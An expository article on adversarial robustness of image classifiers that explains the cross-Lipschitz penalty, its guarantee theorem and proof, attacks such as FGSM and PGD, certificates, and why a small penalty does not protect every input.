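# Regularisation terms and approximate robustness in neural networks

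## Adversarial inputs, gradients and training penalties

A neural network that classifies images can give a different answer after someone changes the image by an amount too small to see. One family of countermeasures adds a penalty, or regularisation term, to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows when the network's outputs react sharply to small changes in the input. Such penalties make networks harder to fool, but they do not by themselves prove that any given answer will stay the same after a small change. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives the central example, the cross-Lipschitz penalty, from a theorem on how far an input must move before the decision can change.

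### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier with K classes is a function f that takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns K class scores, or logits, f_1(x) to f_K(x). The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the second-highest score. For example, a network that gives "cat" 5.0, "dog" 3.0 and "ship" −1.0 predicts "cat" with a margin of 2.0.

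Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labelled examples. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss: turn the scores into probabilities, then take minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. Written out, with the sum running over every class k other than y, it is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(f_k(x) − f_y(x))).

The loss depends only on differences between scores. With two classes, the loss is 0.13 when the correct class leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 2.13 when the wrong class leads by 2. The loss at an input does not depend on the scores at neighbouring inputs, so a network can have a low loss at one input and still misclassify another very close to it.

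An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the network assign x + δ to another class, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Nobody can solve this optimisation problem exactly for a large network with a reasonable amount of computation, so they approximated it, and they still found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise did less damage even at size 1, where the digits were hardly readable but accuracy was still 51%.

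### Norms, dual norms and the input gradient

A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For a two-pixel image changed by (0.03, −0.04), the norms are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.

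The input gradient gives a first estimate of how much such a change can affect a score or the loss. It is the vector of derivatives of that score or loss with respect to the input (training uses derivatives with respect to the weights). If g is the gradient at x, adding a small δ to x changes the score or loss by about g·δ, the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose the function has gradient (3, −4) at the two-pixel image and the budget is 0.1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker does best to move along the gradient, by (0.06, −0.08). This raises the function by 0.5, which is 0.1 times the gradient's ℓ2 norm of 5. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel can move by the full 0.1, so the attacker matches only the gradient's signs and moves by (0.1, −0.1). This raises the function by 0.7, which is 0.1 times the gradient's ℓ1 norm of 7. In both cases, the norm applied to the gradient is the dual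 of the norm that limits the change. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and in general the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state the rule for the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*: to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of its input gradient.

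With many pixels the effect becomes large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every entry of the gradient of a score difference has size 0.001, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm can move the difference by about 2.4 by matching every sign. This is enough to overturn the cat's margin of 2.0. Random noise of the same size typically moves the difference by only about 0.006, because changes with random signs mostly cancel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for linear models and used it to build an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes a single step of size ε along the signs of the loss gradient. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, one of their deep networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

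The first-order rule is exact only for vanishingly small changes. Over a finite distance, the gradient can change at a rate called curvature, which second derivatives describe. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched their experiments, but this result doesn't bound the error for other networks.

### Lipschitz constants

Bounding the change in output between two inputs requires the steepest slope anywhere on the path between them, which a Lipschitz constant supplies. This constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, either over all inputs (global) or within a region (local). For a differentiable function on a convex region, it equals the largest gradient norm in the region, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show for the ℓ2 norm in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

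Suppose a classifier has one input number, x, and two classes, and the difference between its scores is tanh(5x), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The decision changes at x = 0, where the curve crosses zero. The curve is also steepest there, with slope 5, so the global Lipschitz constant is 5. At x = 1 the difference is almost exactly 1. Since it can fall by at most 5 for each unit of movement, the decision cannot change within a distance of 0.2, although the real distance to the boundary is 1. Between x = 0.3 and x = 1.7, the slope never exceeds about 0.9. Using this local constant, a move of up to 0.7 from x = 1 lowers the difference by at most 0.63, so the decision is guaranteed over more than three times the distance given by the global constant.

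The slope at x = 1 is about 0.0009. A straight line with that slope would put the decision boundary about 1,100 units away, but the slope at that point alone does not prove that the boundary is that far away.

The example uses the difference between two scores because both can rise steeply without either overtaking the other. The Lipschitz constant of such a difference is called the cross-Lipschitz constant.

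### What a penalty does to training

With a penalty Ω, training minimises

average loss + λΩ,

where the weight λ sets the price of the unwanted property. Return to two pixels, this time measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative. Images of one class have values (1, 0.1) and images of the other have (−1, −0.1). A linear classifier whose score difference is x₁ + 10x₂ gives each image a margin of 2. So does one whose score difference is 2x₁. Their losses are identical at 0.13, and without a penalty training has no reason to end at one rather than the other. But the first has a gradient of length about 10 and an ℓ2 change of 0.2 defeats it, while the second has a gradient of length 2 and needs a change of 1. Add the squared length of the gradient with λ = 0.01, and the totals become 1.14 and 0.17. Training now favours the classifier that is five times harder to fool. A much larger λ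 would flatten the scores until the classes were barely apart, so choosing λ always means trading one aim against the other.

Ordinary regularisers are not defined in terms of the input gradient. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In a linear model the weights are the gradient, so weight decay reduces sensitivity, but it can also reduce accuracy. When Szegedy and colleagues raised weight decay in a linear MNIST classifier from 0.0001 to 1, the average input change needed to cause misclassification rose from 0.062 to 0.14, and test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. The link between weight size and gradient is weaker in a network with more than one layer. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 2 again has slope 4, while one that multiplies by 2.8 and then by 0.4 has slope 1.12. The squared weights sum to 8 in both, so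 weight decay penalises them equally. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, contains no term for the input gradient.

Either method may still reduce sensitivity as a side effect, though the early evidence was discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that dropout and similar generic methods did not significantly reduce vulnerability. They also penalised the sum of absolute weights, a form of weight decay, in the first layer of an MNIST network. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training error stayed above 5%, while smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but gave no benefit. Hein and Andriushchenko show one MNIST digit for which the ℓ2 change needed to flip the decision was 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with their own penalty. These figures come from a single image, so they don't establish the typical difference between the methods.

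### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The main alternative to a penalty is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-altered images equal weight in the loss, which cut their network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that became standard, which chooses the weights that minimise the average, over training examples, of the highest loss that any change within the budget can produce. Finding that highest loss exactly would give a guarantee on the training examples. In practice an attack only approximates it, so training minimises a value below the true worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes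 adversarial training as a method without guarantees.

Mądry and colleagues used an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and, if the result is outside the budget, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step follows the signs of the gradient, as in FGSM, and moving back means clipping each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

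### Attacks give upper bounds, certificates give lower bounds

Every input has some distance to the nearest point where the decision changes. In the tanh example, that distance is 1 at x = 1. An attacker who tries x = −0.1 and sees the other class has shown that the distance is at most 1.1, and the slope argument gives a lower bound of 0.7. In general, a successful attack gives an upper bound. A lower bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no change within some distance can alter the decision. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better attack might have succeeded.

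Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper limit on the share that no attack within the budget could make the network misclassify. Brau and colleagues use the term for this second share. Stronger attacks lower the measured figure. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network fell from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with twenty.

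Researchers therefore needed a standard test, and most now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers and, in all but two cases, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. One cause was gradient masking, in which gradients mislead attacks and make a network look more robust than it is. The nearly flat stretch of the tanh curve around x = 1 would mislead any attack that relied on the local slope.

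The choice of attack matters even without such a fault. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an adversarially trained network with 71.0% accuracy on clean images, 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, with both attacks at 4/255. For CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) records a highest accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, for a network with 93.6% accuracy on clean images.

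Certificates give a lower bound on the true share. The certified radius at an input is a distance within which the decision provably stays the same, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. The definition requires correct classification because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate proves only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong.

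One way to obtain a certificate is to compute the smallest lead that the predicted class keeps over each rival class anywhere within the budget. If every lead is positive, no attack within that budget can succeed. Exact computation is NP-complete, and the time it takes can grow rapidly with network size, so most methods compute a lower bound on the lead, which is faster to compute, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes. If the bound is negative, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

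The upper and lower bounds on the smallest adversarial change sometimes meet. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) constructed adversarial examples and proved that no smaller change would have worked. Measured exactly in this way, adversarial training increased the change an attacker needs by a factor of 4.2.

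## The cross-Lipschitz penalty

In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko derived a guarantee that no change to a given input below a certain size can alter a classifier's decision. That size is essentially the predicted class's lead over a rival class, divided by the steepest slope of that lead near the input. Ordinary training already tends to raise the lead, so they designed a penalty to lower the slope.

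They presented the result as the first robustness guarantee for individual inputs. Other groups were already using logic solvers and linear programming to check properties of networks, but only very small ones, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018).

### Theorem 2.1 and its proof

Let c be the class the network predicts at an input x, and let j be any other class. The lead of c over j is f_c(x) − f_j(x), where f_k is the network's score for class k. The gradient of this lead with respect to the input, at a point y, is ∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y).

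Input changes are measured here in an ℓp norm, whose dual is ℓq. For a fixed radius R, the local cross-Lipschitz constant for classes c and j, written S_j(R), is the largest ℓq norm that the gradient of the lead reaches within distance R of x.

Theorem 2.1 covers any classifier whose scores have continuous derivatives. It guarantees that the decision at x survives every change shorter than

α = max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / S_j(R) }.

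To prove it, suppose that some change δ, no longer than R, does alter the decision. Then some class j has caught up with c at x + δ. Follow the lead along the straight line from x to x + δ, with t running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The lead at the end is the lead at the start plus all the small gains and losses on the way:

f_c(x+δ) − f_j(x+δ) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) + ∫₀¹ (∇f_c(x+tδ) − ∇f_j(x+tδ))·δ dt.

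The left side is zero or negative, because j has caught up. The integral must therefore have used up the whole initial lead:

f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≤ ∫₀¹ (∇f_j(x+tδ) − ∇f_c(x+tδ))·δ dt.

Hölder's inequality limits the product inside the integral. For any two vectors, a·b is at most ‖a‖_q times ‖b‖_p. (The first-order rule for attacks, budget times dual norm, comes from the same inequality.) Since δ is the same all along the line, its norm comes out in front:

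f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≤ ‖δ‖_p ∫₀¹ ‖∇f_c(x+tδ) − ∇f_j(x+tδ)‖_q dt.

Every point on the line lies within R of x, so the norm in the integral is at most S_j(R). Therefore, ‖δ‖_p is at least (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / S_j(R).

The bound takes the minimum over j because an attacker may go for whichever rival class is easiest to reach. It has a cap at R because the argument only covers changes up to length R. The argument works for every R, so one can pick the R that gives the longest guarantee.

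That last choice matters a lot. For the earlier one-input classifier with score difference tanh(5x), the lead at x = 1 is almost exactly 1, and the true distance to the boundary is also 1.

| R | Steepest slope within R | Lead divided by slope | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| 0.74 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 2.10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
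| 1.0 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The cap limits the guarantee when R is small. When R is large, the neighbourhood includes the steep part of the curve and the fraction drops sharply. The best R is a little above 0.74, where the cap and the fraction are equal.

Weng and colleagues later gave a shorter proof of the same theorem. In their proof, the lead's Lipschitz constant confines the lead to a double cone with its tip at the present value, so the decision is safe up to the distance at which the cone's lower edge reaches zero. They also extended the theorem to networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The original proof does not apply to these units because their slope jumps at zero.

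### Linear classifiers, where the bound is exact

The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. S_j(R) then doesn't depend on R, and R can be as large as one likes, so the cap drops out. If each score is w_j·x, what remains is

α = min over j ≠ c of (w_c − w_j)·x / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

The bound is tight in this case, because Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when δ points in the worst direction, and an attacker can choose that direction.

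For example, a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes might have weights w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (−1, −1). At x = (1, 1) the scores are 2, 1 and −2, so the classifier predicts class 1. Its lead over class 2 is 1, and the gradient of that lead is (2, −1), with length √5. Changing the prediction to class 2 therefore takes an ℓ2 change of at least 1/√5, about 0.45. The lead over class 3 is 4, with gradient (3, 1) of length √10, so changing the prediction to class 3 takes at least 4/√10, about 1.26. The radius is the smaller of these two distances, 1/√5.

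An attacker can make the first two scores equal by moving x directly against (2, −1). The change (−0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45 and takes x to (0.6, 1.2), where both scores are 1.2. The radius depends on the norm. In the ℓ∞ norm the lead of 1 is divided by 2 + 1, giving 1/3, and in the ℓ1 norm it is divided by 2, giving 1/2.

The example also shows the advantage of using differences of scores. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested studying the Lipschitz constant of each score separately. Here score 1 can fall by at most 2 per unit of movement and score 2 can rise by at most 1, so the lead shrinks by at most 3 per unit. This bound is valid but guarantees only 0.33, because no single direction achieves both extremes. Brau and colleagues present a general certificate that divides the margin by √2 times one Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores, which gives 0.31 here. They point out that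 their certificate can also be derived from the denominator of Theorem 2.1.

In an image, each pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the two inputs above are pixels. The second is already at 1 and cannot rise to 1.2, so the smallest successful attack now lowers only the first pixel, from 1 to 0.5. This increases the distance from 0.45 to 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko worked out how to find the smallest such change for a linear classifier of any size. Under an ℓ2 budget, each pixel moves in proportion to its entry in the gradient of the lead until it reaches 0 or 1, and the remaining pixels move further to compensate. Sorting the pixels by when they reach their limit makes the calculation fast, even for large images.

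### From the theorem to a penalty

Training on the theorem directly would mean searching a whole neighbourhood of every training image for its steepest slope. Hein and Andriushchenko used a cheaper stand-in, which takes gradients only at the n training points themselves (and so leaves out the slopes in between):

Ω = (1 / nK²) Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂².

Ω is the squared length of the gradient difference, averaged over all training points i and all pairs of classes l and m. In the three-class example, the squared lengths are 5 for classes 1 and 2, 10 for classes 1 and 3, and 5 for classes 2 and 3. The sum counts each pair in both orders, and a class paired with itself adds zero, so Ω = 2 × 20 / 9 = 40/9, about 4.4.

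Training adds λΩ to the average cross-entropy loss, but Ω can change without a change in robustness. Doubling all the weights in the example doubles both the leads and the slopes, so the radius stays at 0.45. The loss at x falls from 0.33 to 0.13, and the penalty rises from 4.4 to 17.8. With λ = 0.01 the doubled weights have the lower total (0.31 against 0.37), and with λ = 0.1 the original weights do (0.77 against 1.91). The choice of λ therefore partly sets the scale of the scores. The radius grows only if the slopes shrink by a larger factor than the leads.

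Ω has one property that its designers thought important. Add the same function g(x) to every class score. The decision stays the same, and so does the cross-entropy loss, since both depend only on differences between scores. The penalty doesn't change either, because ∇g cancels:

(∇f_l + ∇g) − (∇f_m + ∇g) = ∇f_l − ∇f_m.

Unlike the cross-Lipschitz penalty, a penalty on the individual score gradients also penalises slopes that all the scores share, which an attacker cannot use to change the decision. In the example, the squared lengths of the gradients add up to 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Adding 10x₁ to all three scores raises the sum to 327, although the new classifier makes the same decisions with the same radii.

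Whether this matters in practice is less clear. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised those individual gradients in a second phase of training after the ordinary one. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report better results than the cross-Lipschitz penalty under two attacks, FGSM and DeepFool (which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation), and competitive results under a third. However, they were comparing their own method with a rival. The theory doesn't settle the question, because *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (2020) derives a robustness bound from each of the two quantities but leaves open which bound is tighter.

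Ω also treats all classes alike. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observe, a penalty on the gradient of the loss singles out the correct class.

### Computing the penalty

Automatic differentiation, which also supplies the gradients for ordinary training, can compute Ω for a network of any depth. A forward pass computes the K scores and records each operation. A backward pass through that record gives the derivatives of one score with respect to all the pixels, so K backward passes give all K gradients. The program then takes the difference between each pair of gradients, squares its length and averages the results.

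That gives the value of Ω, but training also requires knowing how each weight affects it. So the software differentiates again, this time with respect to the weights. This produces mixed second derivatives, which describe how a small change in a weight would change the input slopes.

Jakubovitz and Giryes object that, for K classes, the penalty needs K(K−1)/2 differences where theirs needs K gradients. With 10 classes that is 45 differences against 10 gradients, and with 100 classes it is 4,950 against 100. The count is right but overstates the disadvantage, because all the differences come from the same K gradients, and subtracting two vectors takes much less computation than a backward pass through a deep network.

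For a network with one hidden layer, one can write Ω out by hand. Let hidden unit r compute σ(u_r·x), where u_r is its vector of input weights and σ is the activation function, and let score j be the sum of w_jr σ(u_r·x) over all hidden units. Then

Ω = (2 / nK²) Σ_r Σ_s (K Σ_l w_lr w_ls − Σ_l w_lr Σ_m w_ms) (u_r·u_s) Σ_i σ′(u_r·x_i) σ′(u_s·x_i),

where r and s run over hidden units and σ′ is the slope of σ. The formula printed in the 2017 paper lacks the K in front of the first inner sum and has a superfluous sum over training points. Anyone implementing it can check against the linear example (two hidden units that pass the inputs through unchanged): the version above gives 40/9, while leaving out the K gives 4/3.

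### A guarantee for one hidden layer

To calculate a number from Theorem 2.1 for a particular image, one needs S_j(R) or an upper bound on it. Hein and Andriushchenko found a formula for networks with one hidden layer. They used the softplus activation, log(1 + e^(10z))/10, a smoothed version of ReLU whose slope rises steadily from 0 to 1.

The squared length of the gradient of the lead at a point y is a sum over pairs of hidden units:

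‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖₂² = Σ_r Σ_s β_rs σ′(u_r·y) σ′(u_s·y), with β_rs = (w_cr − w_jr)(w_cs − w_js)(u_r·u_s).

Only the slopes σ′ depend on y. If y stays within distance R of x, then u_r·y stays between u_r·x − R‖u_r‖ and u_r·x + R‖u_r‖. Because σ′ is increasing, its smallest and largest values are at the ends of that range. Inserting the largest slopes where β_rs is positive and the smallest where it is negative, then taking the square root of the total, gives an upper bound on S_j(R). As R grows, this bound grows and the fraction in the theorem falls, so a binary search finds the R that gives the largest guarantee.

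The formula is safe but pessimistic because it takes the worst case for each pair of units separately. For example, a network might have one input and two identical hidden units, both with input weight 1, which enter the lead with weights +1 and −1. The units cancel exactly, so the lead has slope zero everywhere. But at x = 0 with R = 0.1, the formula's bound on the slope is 0.96, because it uses the high end of the range for the positive terms and the low end for the negative ones, although no single y gives both.

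A network with 1,024 hidden units has about a million such pairs. With more layers, the method would have to follow almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation would grow rapidly. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore limited the method to one hidden layer.

A simpler, global bound holds for all inputs. The softplus slope never exceeds 1, so the lead can never change faster than ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ times the largest factor by which the input weight matrix stretches any vector. This bound needs no search over R and takes one calculation per pair of classes. To measure how much weaker the global guarantee is than the local one, Hein and Andriushchenko computed both for each test image and averaged the ratio of global to local.

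| Data | No regularisation | Dropout | Weight decay | Cross-Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The local guarantee was better in every setting, by up to about eight times. On MNIST the gap was widest for the network with the penalty, whose global guarantee was on average 21% of the local one. This is probably because the penalty flattens the lead around the training images but does little about steep regions elsewhere, which the global constant has to include. However, a low ratio of global to local guarantee does not by itself show that a network is robust. On CIFAR-10, dropout had the lowest ratio. Both guarantees are also calculated from upper bounds, so the ratios partly measure how loose each formula is.

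Hein and Andriushchenko had expected local Lipschitz constants to work better than global ones, which they thought would obviously be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. They argued that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them, and that a global constant reflects only the transitions.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that whenever local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, another classifier gives those points the same labels and certifies them all with its global constant. The tanh example illustrates this. Replacing tanh(5x) with x removes the sharp transition without changing any decision. The slope is then 1 everywhere, so the global guarantee at x = 1 is 1, the true distance to the decision boundary. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists,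 and Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find it. In their experiments, however, networks trained with a global bound in the objective did obtain useful certificates.

### Experiments with shallow models

For each test image, Hein and Andriushchenko computed two distances in the ℓ2 norm. The lower one was the theorem's guarantee, and the upper one was the length of an actual adversarial change. To find this change, they replaced the scores by their linear approximation at the image, solved for the smallest adversarial change that keeps all pixels between 0 and 1, and adjusted its size by binary search until it reached the decision boundary.

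This attack is fairly weak by later standards. It relies on the gradients at the original image, which are close to the quantities that the penalty shrinks in training. A search that recomputed the gradients along the way might have found smaller changes to the image. The attack distances are therefore best used to compare regularisers under this one attack.

They began with kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to each training image. With the cross-Lipschitz penalty, the training problem for these models is convex, so it has no suboptimal local minima in which training could get stuck. They trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images and measured averages over the 10,000 test images.

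| Kernel model on MNIST | Test error | Average attack distance | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard kernel regulariser | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The penalty gave the lowest error and raised the attack distance by about 60% over the standard regulariser. The guarantee went the other way, from 0.058 down to 0.045. With the penalty, the attack distance is nearly 70 times the guarantee, and the truth could be anywhere in between. Hein and Andriushchenko put the low guarantees down to their bound for kernels, which handles each term of a large sum separately and is looser than the one for neural networks. (The standard regulariser, incidentally, made the model easier to attack than no regulariser at all.)

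The neural networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout, trying two learning rates and four strengths for each method. They trained every combination in three ways: on the plain images, on randomly transformed copies, and with adversarial training, in which altered images replaced half of each batch.

On MNIST the penalty improved both the attack distances and the guarantees, with test error similar to or better than that of the other two methods. Adversarial training also improved both. Random rotations and crops did not make the networks more robust, which surprised the researchers. They found the guarantees "not too far away" from the attack distances, so the theorem was far more informative here than for the kernel models.

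The example digit with distances of 1.2 (weight decay), 1.1 (dropout) and 2.6 (the penalty) comes from these networks. An ℓ2 change of 2.6 is as long as a change of 0.09 to each of the image's 784 pixels. The digit is a 1. It was still plainly a 1 after the shorter changes that altered the answers of the weight decay and dropout networks, which classified it as an 8 and a 7 respectively. The change that altered the penalised network's answer to 8 left an image on the border between 1 and 8, which a person might also call an 8. The penalised kernel model needed a change of 3.5 on the same digit, against 1.2 with the standard regulariser. For another of the digits that the researchers chose to show, the three networks needed changes of 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7.

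The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs. With randomly transformed images, the penalised networks did well on test error and attack distance, but their guarantees were not significantly better than those of the other methods. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that a network with a single hidden layer was too simple for the task, and that its poor accuracy limited how robust it could be. Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy, attack distance and the guarantees compared with training on the plain images.

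The third data set, the German Traffic Sign Benchmark, has 43 kinds of sign, with 34,209 training images and 12,630 test images. On this data set, dropout had significantly lower test error than the penalty and similar attack distances, but slightly lower guarantees. The penalty had larger attack distances than weight decay. Across the three data sets, the penalty had a clear advantage only on the simplest.

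### A 32-layer residual network

In the last experiment, Hein and Andriushchenko trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes through the data. Each block of layers in a residual network adds its output to its own input, which makes deep networks easier to train. They computed the penalty by automatic differentiation.

The attack distances were two to three times those with weight decay or dropout, on both plain and transformed images. This gain was much clearer than that of the shallow networks on the same photographs. But training took ten times as long, and accuracy on clean images was slightly lower.

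The abstract describes that loss of accuracy differently in different versions. On the conference's website, Hein and Andriushchenko promise more robustness "without any loss in prediction performance", but in the paper itself they write "with no or small loss". The second wording fits the residual network's results better.

The experiment produced no certificates, since the formula for S_j(R) covers only one hidden layer. The two- to threefold gain is in upper bounds from a single attack, so the change in the true distances is unknown. Hein and Andriushchenko named tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem. Weng and colleagues agreed that a formula is hard to derive beyond one hidden layer and tried sampling instead. Their method, CLEVER, computes gradients at random points around an input and uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood.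 It runs on large ImageNet networks, but it only estimates S_j(R), and an underestimate yields a radius that is too large.

The theorem has held up better than the experiments. Luo and colleagues still base their general robustness bound on the same pairing of dual norms. A reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper checked the proof and found it correct, but complained in 2017 that the models were very simple and the data sets close to toys. The reviewer also reported finding adversarial examples even at inputs where the gradient was small.

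## Why a small penalty does not protect every input

The guarantee in Theorem 2.1 depends on the steepest slope of the lead throughout a neighbourhood of the input, while the penalty Ω averages squared slopes at the training points alone. Ω can therefore be close to zero, or exactly zero, while a small change to an input still alters the decision. Minimising the loss plus λΩ encourages robustness, but Hein and Andriushchenko overstated the effect when they wrote that it "automatically enforces robustness".

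### The slope at a point and the slope around it

Take a classifier with one input number and two classes, in which the lead of the first class is

1 − 10·max(0, x − 0.1).

The lead is 1 up to x = 0.1, then falls with slope 10 and reaches zero at x = 0.2. If the only training point is x = 0, the gradient there is zero, so Ω is zero too, even though a change of 0.2 in x flips the decision.

The theorem avoids this mistake because it uses the steepest slope within a distance R. For R up to 0.1, that slope is zero and the guarantee is R itself. For any larger R, the slope is 10 and the guarantee is the lead divided by 10, which is 0.1. The best guarantee is therefore 0.1, which is half the true distance but correct. The penalty Ω would still be zero if the bend were at 0.001 and the slope beyond it were 1,000, even though the decision would then flip at 0.002.

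The theorem requires continuous derivatives, and this function has a corner at 0.1. A short piece of parabola can replace the corner, so that the slope rises steadily from 0 at x = 0.09 to 10 at x = 0.11. The function is unchanged outside that stretch, so Ω is still zero and the decision still flips at 0.2, and the theorem now guarantees a radius of about 0.108. Softplus, the smoothed ReLU in Hein and Andriushchenko's networks, also rounds the corner. With its constant raised from 10 to 100, the decision still flips almost exactly at 0.2, and the slope at the training point is only 0.0005. With their value of 10, the bend is so gradual that the slope at the training point is already 2.7, and Ω would be noticeably above zero. Alternatively, one can keep the corner and use Weng and colleagues' version of the theorem for ReLU networks, which replaces the gradient with one-sided slopes.

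A reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper reported finding adversarial examples at inputs with small gradients. As with the kinked function, the gradient may have been small at the input and larger nearby. This is a simpler explanation than the reviewer's, which was that the ℓp norm might be a poor measure of how similar two images look. But a small lead at those images could have had the same effect, and the reviewer named no network or attack and gave no figures.

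To close this gap, one needs an upper bound on the gradient throughout the neighbourhood. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes a way to calculate one, called Fast-Lip. It works out which ReLU units could switch on or off within the neighbourhood, then finds the largest value that each entry of the gradient could take. A limit on curvature would also do. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, proved that if the lead at x is γ, its gradient there has ℓ2 length b, and its curvature nowhere in the neighbourhood exceeds a, then the decision is safe up to a distance of

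(√(b² + 2aγ) − b) / a,

or up to the edge of the neighbourhood if that is nearer. With a lead of 1, a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature limit of 2, this gives 0.95. A straight line with the same gradient would put the boundary 10 away. The result is only a guarantee if a really is an upper limit, and in their experiments they estimated it from samples.

### An average over training points

Suppose a network has 1,000 training points. The gradient of the lead has squared length 0.01 at 999 of them and 100 at the other, so the average is about 0.11. (With two classes, Ω is half this average, because half the pairs in its sum compare a class with itself.) If every margin is 1, a linear estimate puts the decision boundary 10 away from each of the 999 points but only 0.1 away from the last. A network with a squared length of 0.11 at every point would have the same penalty, and its boundary would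 be about 3 away from all of them.

The average limits how many training points can be steep. When it is 0.11, at most 11% of them can have a squared gradient length of 1 or more, and at most 0.11% can have one of 100 or more. So a low penalty is good evidence about most of the training set, but it doesn't rule out exceptions or identify them.

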